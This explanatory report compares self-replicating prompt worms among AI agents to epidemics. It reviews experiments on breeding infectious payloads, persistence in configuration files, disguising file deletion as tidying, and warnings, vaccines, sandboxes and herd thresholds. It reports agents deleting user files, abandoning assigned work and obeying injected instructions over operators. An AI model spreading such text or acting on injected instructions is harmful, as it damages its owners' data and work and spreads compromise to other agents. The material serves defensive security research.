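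In Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired meetings, some payloads kept spreading even though they changed a great deal. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original idea was gone. They tested for the idea separately by asking agents questions designed to reveal it and having a model score the answers from 0 to 2. In several chains, this score fell over ten hops while the infection rate did not.

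Some payloads changed as they spread from agent to agent. One began as an argument for the rights of AI systems and ended as a custom of greeting the next agent as a real being. Another was initially about the superiority of American technology, but later agents were discussing their dependence on Linux. A third, about the supremacy of AI, merged with the default personality file, and the agents carrying it introduced themselves as resourceful and direct.

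The two experiments therefore disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues tracked one particular worm, so they counted a copy that had lost its instructions as a failure. Papadopoulos and colleagues also counted descendants that had changed into something else as part of the spread. Such drift is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants a specific action, but it may not help somebody trying to stop agents from wasting their time on self-spreading text.

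The breeding programme produced payloads that limited drift by including instructions to copy them verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its personality file with the payload's full text. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily, and its payloads survived in additional files that agents shared word for word. The four action payloads also included instructions to make exact copies, which helps to explain their steady infection rates.

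### Mutation and selection

A language model processes the meaning of the text it copies, so its changes have a direction from the start. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that retelling tended to move a message towards something agents would accept more easily. Genetic mutations, by contrast, arise regardless of whether they help or harm the organism, and natural selection sorts them afterwards.

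A model can therefore make a text more acceptable in a single hop, without many failed variants dying out first. Its changes can also leave the text coherent, whereas a random change to a sentence usually damages it. But the model may just as easily remove the part that makes the next agent pass the text on. If many agents use the same model, they may also make similar changes independently. Two lineages could then come to resemble each other because of how they were copied, and a family tree based on their similarities would be misleading.

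Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for selection by running the four action payloads through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each. Between meetings they erased everything except the personality file, so they had only one text to compare. All four payloads were still spreading at the end, and the advertisement and the installation script had accumulated changes. In the other two, changes appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original.

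A result from the study of molecular evolution, Manfred Eigen's error threshold, offers a possible explanation. Suppose that a share Q of copies stay intact and that an intact copy causes σ times as many new infections as an altered one. If altered copies never change back, the original can persist alongside them only if

Qσ > 1

If 80% of copies stay intact, the original has to spread at least 1.25 times as well as the altered versions to persist. If both spread equally well, the intact share falls by a fifth at every hop, to about 1% after 20 hops. By this reasoning, changes to the file-deletion payload probably made it less infectious, while the advertisement could change and still spread almost as well.

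Some altered versions of the advertisement and the installation script infected more agents than the originals when the researchers tested each version in 50 new meetings. Successful changes included softer wording, a recommendation from a named agent and a growing list of earlier carriers. One version of the advertisement told agents they were free to alter it.

This is the best evidence so far that selection can make a prompt worm more infectious, but it is not strong. A rate of around 50% measured in 50 meetings has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and one of several strains compared with the original may look better by luck. With only 20 meetings per hop, a strain can also spread through the population by chance, even if it is no more infectious than the others. A firmer test would be to repeat the 20 hops several times and check whether the same kinds of change prevail.

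The habits of the model that writes the payloads can also easily look like effects of selection. Many of the bred payloads referred to consciousness, resonance or networks of nodes, regardless of the idea they were meant to spread. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5 for new payloads and compared these, before any selection, with the bred ones. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new payloads and 99% of the bred ones. References to resonance appeared in 29% and 22%, and predictions of a coming unity in 50% and 14%. Most of this style evidently came from the model that wrote the payloads.

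The style may still help a little. When the researchers removed these themes, harmful ideologies generally spread less well, although one rewritten payload did better than the original. They also shifted the internal activity of two models in the direction associated with the themes, and both models became more likely to message other agents. The researchers caution that this direction may also have captured explicit appeals to spread the message, which would produce the same effect.

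### Does harm slow the spread?

A disease that kills its host quickly has less time to infect others. In an SIR model with an additional death rate α for infected hosts, the reproduction number is

R0 = β / (γ + α)

Higher mortality lowers R0 unless it comes with a higher infection rate β, so biologists often expect a compromise between harm and spread. After Australia released the deadly myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, strains that killed more slowly became common.

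Carrying out a harmful instruction does not kill an infected agent and may not stop it from spreading the text. In all 90 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the payload was still in the agent's configuration file after five restarts, whichever of the three harmful tasks it carried. Harmful prompt worms spread less mainly because models refuse to follow them, which lowers the transmission rate β but does not shorten the infection.

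The evidence from Papadopoulos and colleagues fits this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the benign ideas but none of the harmful ideologies. The researchers bred the final harmful texts on Gemini 3 Flash, which could have made them less effective on Haiku, but earlier attempts to breed them on Haiku itself had all failed.

Zhang and colleagues claim that their worm's success does not depend on its payload at all. Their own figures show otherwise:

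| Model | Collecting information about the computer | Wasting computing resources | Taking orders from a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 75% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 85% | 69% |
| GLM-5 | 69% | 51% | 47% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51% | 43% | 26% |
| All models | 69% | 62% | 57% |

Each figure in the bottom row is based on 750 trials, so chance would very rarely produce a gap of 12 percentage points. The route of infection mattered more, with a gap of 31 points between add-ons and links. The payload mattered most for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, which was about half as likely to take orders from a remote server as to collect information. The order was reversed for Minimax-M2.5, with the remote-control payload succeeding most often.

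Success also required carrying out the harmful task, and the study reports copying separately for each payload only for Minimax-M2.5. That model passed the worm on in 95% of trials with the first payload, 91% with the second and 98% with the third. Copying varied by 7 points across payloads and overall success by 19, so the claim of independence from the payload is more accurate for copying, at least on a compliant model.

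Refusal depends on how harmful a text appears to the model, which can differ from how harmful it is. The payload that fetched orders from a server could do the most damage, but the damaging part was on the server and could change later. The breeding programme also produced reassuring descriptions of harmful actions, such as presenting file deletion as routine tidying. Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted files and passed the text on when given that description, but the usual breeding method had failed to produce a working version, so the researchers had to use a stronger model to write it. A payload for stealing secrets never spread on Haiku despite repeated attempts. Harmfulness therefore made a working payload harder to develop, and sometimes prevented it.

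Harmless payloads have little advantage on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which treated self-replication itself as a reason to refuse. The researchers tried and failed to breed benign action payloads that would spread on Sonnet, using agents with an empty personality file. The analogy with virulence does not hold here, because reproducing does not in itself make a virus less infectious.

Damage could still shorten infections in practice if it led owners to notice a problem and clean up their agents. In the coding teams that took up the idea of AI supremacy, agents abandoned their assigned work, which a real employer would probably notice. A worm that did not disrupt the work might go undetected for longer. None of these experiments included owners who could intervene, so they do not show how strongly this would favour mild infections.

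## Experiments on immunity: warnings, training and cures

An animal that recovers from an infection often resists the same pathogen later, because its immune system keeps cells that recognise particular molecules on it. A vaccine can give similar protection by imitating an infection. The protection is specific, so a person who is immune to measles can still catch mumps. How long it lasts depends on the disease. People who have had measles rarely catch it again, whereas immunity to influenza fades within a few years, partly because the virus changes.

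An agent has no such memory by default, because it keeps no record of a malicious message once its context ends, whether it complied or refused. Researchers have therefore tried to add protection from outside, in four places.

| Protection | Where it is | What it works against | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune memory in animals | Long-lived cells | One strain, and sometimes its relatives | After months, years or a lifetime |
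| Written warning | The system prompt or a persistent file | Requests that fit its description | When somebody or something edits the file |
| False memory | The agent's stored memories | Prompts like the one in the memory | When the agent loses the memory or stops recalling it |
| Cure image in *Cowpox* | The agent's image album | One infectious image and some variants of it | When the album discards the cure |
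| Adversarial training | The model's weights | Attacks like those used in training | When the operator changes the model |

### Infections that outlast a restart

The persistent file that serves as an agent's memory may preserve an infection rather than any protection against it. In the 90 restart tests by Zhang and colleagues, the worm's text always survived in the configuration file, but the agents did not always act on it, so a session in which an agent ignores the worm is no sign of recovery. On average, the agents carried out the harmful task after 82% of restarts if the worm had arrived by link, 90% if it had come with an add-on, and 78% if another agent had sent the text directly.

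These tests apparently used only Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model in the study. When Papadopoulos and colleagues planted a payload in Claude Sonnet 4.6's personality file, the model deleted the payload and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Some agents can therefore clear an infection without help, but only because their model already treats such text as an attack. An earlier infection does not make them more resistant to the next one.

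### A warning against self-spreading text

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning by adding one paragraph to the end of OpenClaw's default personality file. The paragraph told the agent that many other agents had caught self-spreading ideas. If anyone asked it to do something and pass the request on, the warning told it to refuse and help stop the spread. The researchers used their first draft of the warning without tuning it.

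In the default set-up, a carrier with the payload in its personality file infected the other agent in 55% of meetings. None of the four action payloads spread among agents with the warning.

The researchers then tried to breed payloads that could overcome the warning, using agents that ran Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that wrote the variants had full records of the failed conversations, so it had what it needed to work around the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond the first hop. Most never persuaded a single agent. In a few cases an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on, which also ended the chain. The most successful payload was a version of the advertisement with a much subtler request to spread it, which infected a warned agent in about 5% of meetings.

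If a payload kept a 5% rate at every hop, each carrier would need more than 20 meetings for an outbreak to grow. The breeding method was not good at finding such weak payloads, because it tried each candidate in only three meetings per hop. A payload with a 5% chance of success would fail in all three meetings at the first hop 86% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the warning stops strongly infectious payloads of this kind, but weaker evidence about payloads that could spread slowly through a very large network.

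Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the warning works because it describes exactly what a payload needs in order to spread. All the payloads they managed to breed needed a clear, prominent request to pass the text on, and stopped spreading without one. The warning therefore works whether the payload is about whales or cryptocurrency. This makes it less specific than most biological immunity and more like the universal influenza vaccine that researchers have long sought, which would target parts of the virus that hardly change.

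The warning might not stop a text that spreads without asking to be passed on. The paper cites an experiment in which agents shifted one another's preferences through seemingly harmless conversation. A payload might also persuade a model to ignore its system prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues still think the defender has the advantage, because a small change to the warning could probably stop a new payload that took great effort to develop.

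Warned agents often also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its personality file. In one case, the cured agent replaced the payload with a description of how it had been manipulated and some new rules. One rule was not to follow instructions in its own file blindly. Another was to consult other agents when unsure, which might help against a corrupted file but would also give the next infected agent a chance to manipulate it.

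### Three levels of caution in AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written warnings. They took the warnings from guides and templates published by OpenClaw users and tested three levels, each adding to the one before. The first gave general advice, such as treating links with suspicion and asking before acting in public. The second told the agent that web pages, documents and other people's messages were data, not instructions. The third named the agent's configuration files and told it never to change them because of a message, a web page or an add-on's setup instructions.

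| Route | No warning | General caution | Outside text is data | Configuration files protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared link | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Marketplace add-on | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Text sent directly | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The figures are averages over four models, with 180 trials at each level of warning. Each route had only 60 trials per level, so the apparent rise from 65% to 75% for add-ons could easily be chance. The overall difference between 55% and 53% could be too. The strongest warning clearly helped, but if these rates are taken as the chance of transmission, it only raised the number of contacts per infected agent needed for an outbreak to grow, from about 1.5 to 2.7.

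Zhang and colleagues examined records of the failures. Most often, the model had read the warning and the worm's instructions in the same file, given them equal authority and followed the worm, whose numbered steps were easier to act on. This explains why a warning does little once the worm is in the file, but not why the agent saved the worm there when the warning was already present and the worm was still only a message or an add-on.

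### Why the warnings performed so differently

Both studies found that general caution protects agents only weakly, but their results differ on how well a more specific warning works. OpenClaw's default personality file includes an instruction to treat a user's files with respect. Yet The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 agents given this file still deleted a home directory containing passwords and a programming project, after a payload described the contents as a previous user's mess.

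The difference is partly due to how the text arrives. In the paired meetings it came only in messages from another agent, whereas Zhang and colleagues also used links and add-ons. Half of the add-on attacks succeeded despite the strongest warning. But text sent directly still succeeded in 35% of trials, so the route doesn't explain the whole difference.

The warnings also differed in content. None of the three levels in AgentWorm mentioned requests to pass text on. In the strongest, agents were told to distrust "untrusted content", so they had to decide whether a helpful colleague in a shared channel counted as untrusted. An agent can recognise a request to copy and forward something without knowing anything about the sender.

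Surprisingly, payloads bred to defeat a warning did worse against it than payloads written without the warning in mind. People wrote the AgentWorm messages from fixed templates and did not adapt them to the three warnings. An attacker who adapted them would probably exceed 37%. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the language model Kimi K2.5 to write nearly all their payloads, and it produced some themes more often than others. Their search may never have tried AgentWorm's disguise, a routine setup step for new members of a group, against the warning.

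Finally, the experiments used different models. The breeding trial against the warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted all the harmful ideologies even without it. The AgentWorm average includes Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which complied readily throughout. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agents in AgentWorm the warning against self-spreading text and testing each model on its own.

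### Repeated attempts

An infected agent in AgentWorm could approach the same target up to three times, which raised the infection rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. Of the trials that failed at the first attempt, 52% succeeded at the second or third. By contrast, an animal that has just fought off a virus is normally much harder to infect with it again.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repetition weakens a model's safety training, but this may only partly explain why some second attempts succeeded. Elsewhere they attribute most of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures to technical problems in processing its output, not to refusals. In some cases, the agent may therefore have been willing from the start and only made the change correctly on the second attempt.

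In either case, an agent resists each attempt only with some probability. If a payload has a 5% chance of infecting a warned agent on each independent attempt, it has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. An agent could avoid this by saving a note of each attack it refuses and rereading its notes later to help it recognise the next attempt.

### False memories as vaccines

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre, 2025) tested a similar idea using false memories in a simulated chemical research facility run by seven agents. An attacker controlled one agent and used it to send malicious instructions that could spread through the others and cause an explosion. A "passive vaccine" gave each agent a false memory of receiving such an instruction and handling it safely. An "active vaccine" added a memory of warning the other agents.

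Any such defence may make agents too suspicious to work together, so the researchers also measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine reduced the share of runs that ended in an explosion from 23.3% to 10%, with no measurable loss of cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* concludes that the vaccines preserve both security and helpfulness better than written safety instructions alone.

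The vaccines may have done better because a false memory shows the agent one example of what to refuse, while an instruction to be careful doesn't specify limits, so the agent may apply it too widely. These results came out in February 2025, and newer models may be better at telling odd requests from dangerous ones.

Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning could also make agents less cooperative. One warned agent told its partner that it had treated a message as a probable attack, and apologised in case the message had been a genuine system test. Agents sometimes need to pass on legitimate instructions, for example when a coordinator changes a file format and asks each agent to inform the next. The trials counted infections but did not measure how often the warning would block such instructions.

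These vaccines work because an agent relies on its stored memories, but an attacker can exploit that reliance too. Someone who can insert a false memory of refusing an attack could also insert one of approving it.

### A cure that spreads

Edward Jenner protected people against smallpox in 1796 by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. The paper *Cowpox* gives that name to a harmless image that spreads among agents and displaces a harmful one. The researchers used the simulated population from *Agent Smith*, in which a harmful image spreads from album to album because the software nearly always picks it.

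A few defended agents check their own output for signs of infection. When one finds them, it makes a cure by altering either the harmful image or an ordinary one so that the software will pick the altered image instead of the harmful one. It sends the cure to its partners, which store it and send it on. An agent with the cure in its album is protected even if it has never had the harmful image.

The researchers placed four defended agents in a population of 128 and tested four versions of the attack:

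| | Without the cure | With the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving in round 32 | 81–91% | 51–64% |
| Misbehaving in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Highest share misbehaving at once | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The cure ended the outbreak, but only after most agents had been infected, because the defended agents could not make a cure until the harmful image reached them. With 16 defended agents, the peak infection rate fell to about 40%. The detector missed 12.5% of harmful outputs in a single check, but the cure still worked because defended agents usually encountered the image several times and had more chances to notice it.

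In the researchers' equations, the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones. The researchers argue that a defender can always meet this condition, because a cure only has to outcompete the harmful image for selection, while the harmful image must also produce the attacker's chosen output. The attacker can still move first. When the researchers altered a cure to make a new harmful image and released it in round 65, it caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak. Some agents therefore had partial immunity to the new strain, as people often do to a new strain of influenza.

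The immunity lasts only as long as the cure stays in the agent's album. Albums have limited space, so agents with small ones lose both the harmful image and the cure sooner, and can then be infected again. The cure can also make conversations across the population monotonous, because defended agents tend to send out only one or two cure images.

All this happened in a single simulated environment, where software stored and forwarded each image unchanged. For a text cure to spread, models would have to copy it themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to copy even benign self-copying text, would probably refuse a self-copying cure too. A cure could also do damage, as the Welchia computer worm did in 2003. Welchia removed an earlier worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic disrupted many networks.

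### Training against an automated attacker

Training can make a model more resistant to prompt infections before deployment. The resistance is in the model's weights, so it remains after an agent's context is cleared, and every agent that runs the model shares it. This is closer to inherited resistance in a breed of animal than to immunity an individual acquires.

OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting and still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. This resembles how pathogens and hosts evolve in response to each other, except that engineers could stop the process. They then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

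OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in settings not used in training. It also found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, which answers the concern that the model might seem safer only because it does less. The figure covers prompt injections in general, and there is no separate rate for those that copy themselves. Cross reported that OpenAI plans to train future models against self-reproduction as well.

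### What a 0.05% success rate would mean

If every contact had a 0.05% chance of passing on an infection, an outbreak could grow only if each infected agent had more than 2,000 contacts with susceptible agents. An email assistant that writes to 10 others a day and stays infected for two days has 20 contacts, which gives a reproduction number of 0.01, or one new infection for every hundred infected assistants. Very large audiences could still be a problem, since a single post that 40,000 agents read would infect 20 of them on average.

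But 0.05% is an average over many attacks, whereas a worm carries one attack from agent to agent. Suppose that one attack in 200 works 10% of the time and the others never work. The average is still 0.05%, but a worm using the successful attack would need only a little more than 10 contacts per infected agent to keep spreading. Real attacks do differ this much. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning and succeeded in up to 95% or more of attempts on GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says only that the rate is "below 10%".

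The figure also applies to direct injections, which usually means text addressed directly to the model. A prompt worm normally arrives indirectly, in an email, a file or a web page. OpenAI reports that its latest model at the time resisted more than 97% of attacks in several tests of indirect injection through browsers and developer tools. A failure rate just under 3% would put the threshold at about 34 contacts instead of 2,000.

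An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. When human testers and GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios, the humans succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. The human results alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. GPT-5.6 has trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its low failure rate against GPT-Red is weaker evidence of how it would fare against an attacker with different methods.

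Attackers can also practise. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red then used them on the real agent, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new product worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker could rehearse against a widely used open-source agent by running a copy of it.

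On the other hand, 0.05% could overstate the danger, because an agent that falls for an attack does not always pass on a working copy. If only one successful attack in ten produced a working copy, the threshold would rise from 2,000 contacts to 20,000.

In a post about designing agents, OpenAI says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filtering inputs is not enough to stop them. To protect its Atlas browser, OpenAI says it continually searches for new attacks and releases defences against them, ideally before anyone else uses the attacks. Manufacturers similarly update influenza vaccines as the virus changes, but attackers can study a defence before designing a new attack, which a virus cannot do.

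## Patching and herd protection among deployed agents

A patch for a code worm usually removes a mistake. After programmers repaired the overflow in fingerd, the utility still did everything its users wanted. A prompt worm, by contrast, exploits an ability that people want. An email assistant, for example, has to read requests from other people and act on some of them. If its developer made it ignore every request in an email, worms could not infect it that way, but it also could not accept a meeting invitation.

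### Why following instructions has no patch

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. The post describes an email that OpenAI's automated attacker planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI could not simply stop the agent from reading the inbox or sending email, because the user needed it to do both.

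SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries prevent, became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, with no equivalent fix to end it. He recommends treating a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders trick into using its special privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be confusable. Developers should therefore assume that it will sometimes obey the wrong person, he argues, and use fixed rules in the surrounding software to limit what it can then do.

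Under one such rule, a model processing somebody's text has only that person's privileges. In the spring greeting example, Ana's assistant would lose the power to send email in her name as soon as it read the stranger's message. It could not pass the note on to Ben, but it could not answer the stranger either. According to The Record, the rule's proposer acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

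*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes narrower limits, based on the sequence of events that a persistent worm needs:

outside text enters a file → a model later reads the file → the agent takes a high-risk action

Agents do each of these things in ordinary work, so the defence targets the sequence. The software labels text from outside, keeps the label when an agent saves the text, and stops the saved text from re-entering a context where it could influence risky actions. It also seals the configuration files that load automatically, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and removes risky abilities from an agent that has had to read outside material. The paper proves that no worm can complete the sequence if the software enforces these rules, and reports that they blocked all of its test attacks without disrupting ordinary work. The proof covers worms that travel through saved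 files, but not those that spread when an assistant forwards a note in the same session without saving it.

### Stopping the damage but not the copying

Zhang and colleagues tested their worm against two controls that OpenClaw already has and that work outside the model. The first restricts the commands an agent can run on its computer, either to six harmless ones, such as listing files, or to none. The second is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot change outside files. They ran 180 trials of each control, divided among four models, and compared the results with the earlier trials on the same models.

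| | No control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm saved in the configuration file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful task carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Worm passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the damage but left copying almost unchanged. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool, so the agent could still write the worm into its configuration and send it to other agents. The small declines in saving and passing on the worm could be due to chance.

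Zhang and colleagues call the resulting agents asymptomatic carriers. The injected polio vaccine similarly prevents paralysis, but a vaccinated person can still carry the virus in the gut and pass it on. The owner of a carrier agent has less reason to look for an infection that does no visible harm. If the owner later relaxes the restriction, the harmful task can run at the next restart.

Even the zero for harmful tasks may overstate the protection. Zhang and colleagues say in one passage that the payload that takes orders from a remote server does not need the command tool, so disabling that tool would not stop it. In the defence test, however, this payload fetched its orders with a command-line program, so the restriction blocked it. A version that used the agent's own web tool might have got through.

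The sandbox worked because OpenClaw discarded all file changes at the end of the session, so the worm never reached the real configuration file, regardless of the model's judgement. The result depends on what counts as an infection. On the test network each message opened a new session, so an agent could remember the worm only by saving it. In a longer session, an agent could still pass on a worm while the text remained in its context. The sandbox limits how long such an infection lasts but does not prevent it. It also discards useful changes, such as a preference the owner wanted the agent to remember.

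A sandbox that protects files may still let agents communicate. In a test by Wu and colleagues, two containers exchanged data. Turning off the receiving container's network connection stopped the exchange but still let the container run programs. Another tool, Harbor, gave each project its own network, and an attempt to read directly from one container to another failed.

Sandboxes can also have ordinary software flaws. HEAL Security describes one that let an OpenClaw agent break out of its container and reach the host computer. OpenClaw's developers could patch that flaw without removing anything users needed.

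### Which controls people enable

To see whether people use these controls, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files on 27 April 2026. They found 104 files, including 36 backups of configurations that people had run and 14 files from active deployments. None of these 50 files restricted commands or enabled the sandbox, though 29 of the 36 backups required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent. Authentication does not stop a prompt worm, because the worm arrives in messages that the agent is already allowed to read.

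For the backups, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 9.7%. The same calculation for the 14 active deployments gives an upper limit of about 23%. These intervals assume a random sample, but people who publish their configuration may differ from other owners. The most careful owners are probably underrepresented because the files can contain secrets. An owner may also run the whole agent on a separate machine, which the file would not show. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the 40,000 active agents lack a sandbox. It shows that many people who thought about security protected the connection to their agent but left its tools unrestricted.

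Ready-made personality files would not have helped much. Of 393 in two community collections, 216 contained no security instructions. The paper says in one place that none of the files told the agent to protect its configuration files from other agents, and in another that fewer than five did.

Some owners had tried stricter settings and run into trouble. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. In another case, permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all other commands, which defeated the purpose of requiring approval. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default.

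Commercial products are harder to judge from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Some of the other 21 may have one that their developers do not mention. For seven of the 13 products for building business agents, developers described optional safeguards but no sandbox, which leaves much of the decision about safeguards to the customer.

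### Who installs the fix

When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on Atlas, the company trained a more resistant model and moved all Atlas users to it without requiring them to install anything. By contrast, about two-thirds of the servers infected in Code Red's main outbreak were still unpatched almost two weeks later.

A central model update does not delete a worm from an agent's files, just as Microsoft's patch did not remove Conficker from infected computers. However, a more resistant model may ignore the worm's text or delete it. A mistake in an update also reaches all the model's users at once. Staufer and colleagues list safety regressions, in which a new version is less safe than the old one, among the risks of depending on a few models.

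People who run their own agents may depend on several suppliers. If an OpenClaw agent uses a model on a company's servers, it benefits when the company improves that model. But OpenClaw itself runs on the owner's computer, so if its developers turned the sandbox on by default, each owner would still have to install the new version.

The response to OpenClaw's ordinary security flaws suggests this could take a while. In February 2026 the company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels that outsiders could reach and found 40,214 copies of the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attackers could take complete control of the host computer in 12,812 cases. According to HEAL Security, 78% of the exposed copies were older than the 29 January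 release, which fixed three serious flaws. But owners had only had a few weeks to update, and those who leave a control panel open to the internet are probably less careful than most.

Developers have less control over models that people download. If a developer releases a more resistant model, the old one keeps working until its operator decides to replace it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search with the company Censys that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using downloaded models. Nearly half let the model use tools. At least 201 used prompts that removed safety guardrails, according to SecurityWeek.

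Operators also have to know that a fix matters. NewMaxx (2026) describes an Ollama flaw that let outsiders read passwords and other users' conversations from a server's memory. The fix came out on 25 February 2026, but the release notes did not mention security. Researchers disclosed the flaw on 5 May, so for more than two months many operators did not know they needed the update.

### The herd threshold

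If not every agent gets a fix, the protected ones may still shield the rest. Suppose that a share v of agents is completely immune and that infected agents contact others at random. Of the R0 infections that one agent would otherwise cause, a share v now fails, which leaves

R = R0(1 − v)

The infection dies out if R is below 1, which requires

v > 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 2, just over half of the agents have to be immune. With an R0 of 10, more than 90% do.

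Zhang and colleagues did not calculate a herd threshold, but the figures for their most compliant model, Minimax-M2.5, imply one. The result depends on which figure serves as R0:

| Figure | What it counts | Immune share needed | Unprotected agents allowed among 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | New infections per cycle | 76% | 9,500 |
| 32 | New infections over a whole infection, in the paper's continuous model | 97% | 1,250 |
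| 84 | 4.2 new infections in each of 20 cycles | 98.8% | 480 |

The figure of 32 fits the definition of R0, but 4.2 does not because it covers only one cycle. The 32 is lower than 84 because new cases in the continuous model can infect others within the same cycle, so fewer infections per agent produce the same growth. If an operator relied on 4.2 and protected 76% of agents, the worm would still infect about 93% of the unprotected ones, by the paper's formula.

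Shorter infections reduce the share of agents that must be protected to stop the spread. If owners cleaned up half of the infected agents in each cycle, an infection would last two cycles on average instead of 20. R0, counted directly, would fall from 84 to 8.4, and the threshold for protection would fall from 98.8% to 88%.

Most protections for agents are only partly effective. If a protection prevents a share e of infections, then the share of agents that needs it is

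v > (1 − 1/R0) / e

When e is small, this can exceed 100%, which means that the infection could spread even if every agent had the protection. The highest R0 that universal use can contain is 1/(1 − e). The experiments give these rough values:

| Protection | Success rate without and with it | Share of infections prevented | Highest R0 it can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted commands | 76% → 70% | 8% | 1.1 |
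| Strongest warning in AgentWorm | 65% → 37% | 43% | 1.8 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning | 55% → 5% | 91% | 11 |

The middle row is only a stand-in for transmission because it uses the rate of complete success, which also requires the harmful task to run. The last row comes from different agents and payloads. Still, restricting commands clearly provides almost no herd protection, because it protects only the agent's owner. The sandbox prevents all infections that need a saved file, so it could also protect other agents if enough owners turned it on.

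### Where the protected agents are

The herd immunity threshold assumes that immune agents are scattered at random, but sandboxes and updates tend to arrive company by company. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 agents that contact only their colleagues, and R0 is 4, so the threshold is 75%. One company protects all its agents and the other protects 600. Overall, 80% are immune, which is above the threshold, but in the second company R is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so an outbreak can still grow there. Measles breaks out in the same way in communities with low vaccination rates inside well-vaccinated countries.

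Uneven contacts can also help the defender. In the invented network described earlier, one agent in ten has 32 contacts, the others have two, and R0 is about 2.1. Under the simple formula, operators would need to protect 53% of agents. Protecting only the hubs, 10% of the total, would reduce R to about 0.07, because the remaining agents have too few contacts to sustain the worm. An operator with limited time should therefore start with the agents that read from and write to the most others. The same applies to a shared document that infects many readers.

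The formula also assumes a single strain. A model that has learned to refuse one payload may accept another, so the share of immune agents differs for each worm. A sandbox avoids this problem because it discards the saved text regardless of its wording.

### Agents that share a model

Agents that use the same model are the most likely to be immune or vulnerable together. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, though nine let users choose among models from different companies. The index counts products rather than copies in use, and each family includes several versions that may differ in how easily they comply with malicious prompts. Self-run models are also concentrated in a few families. *Silent Brothers*, Red Sky Alliance's reprint of the SentinelLABS study, reports that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the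 three most common families, in that order, however the researchers counted.

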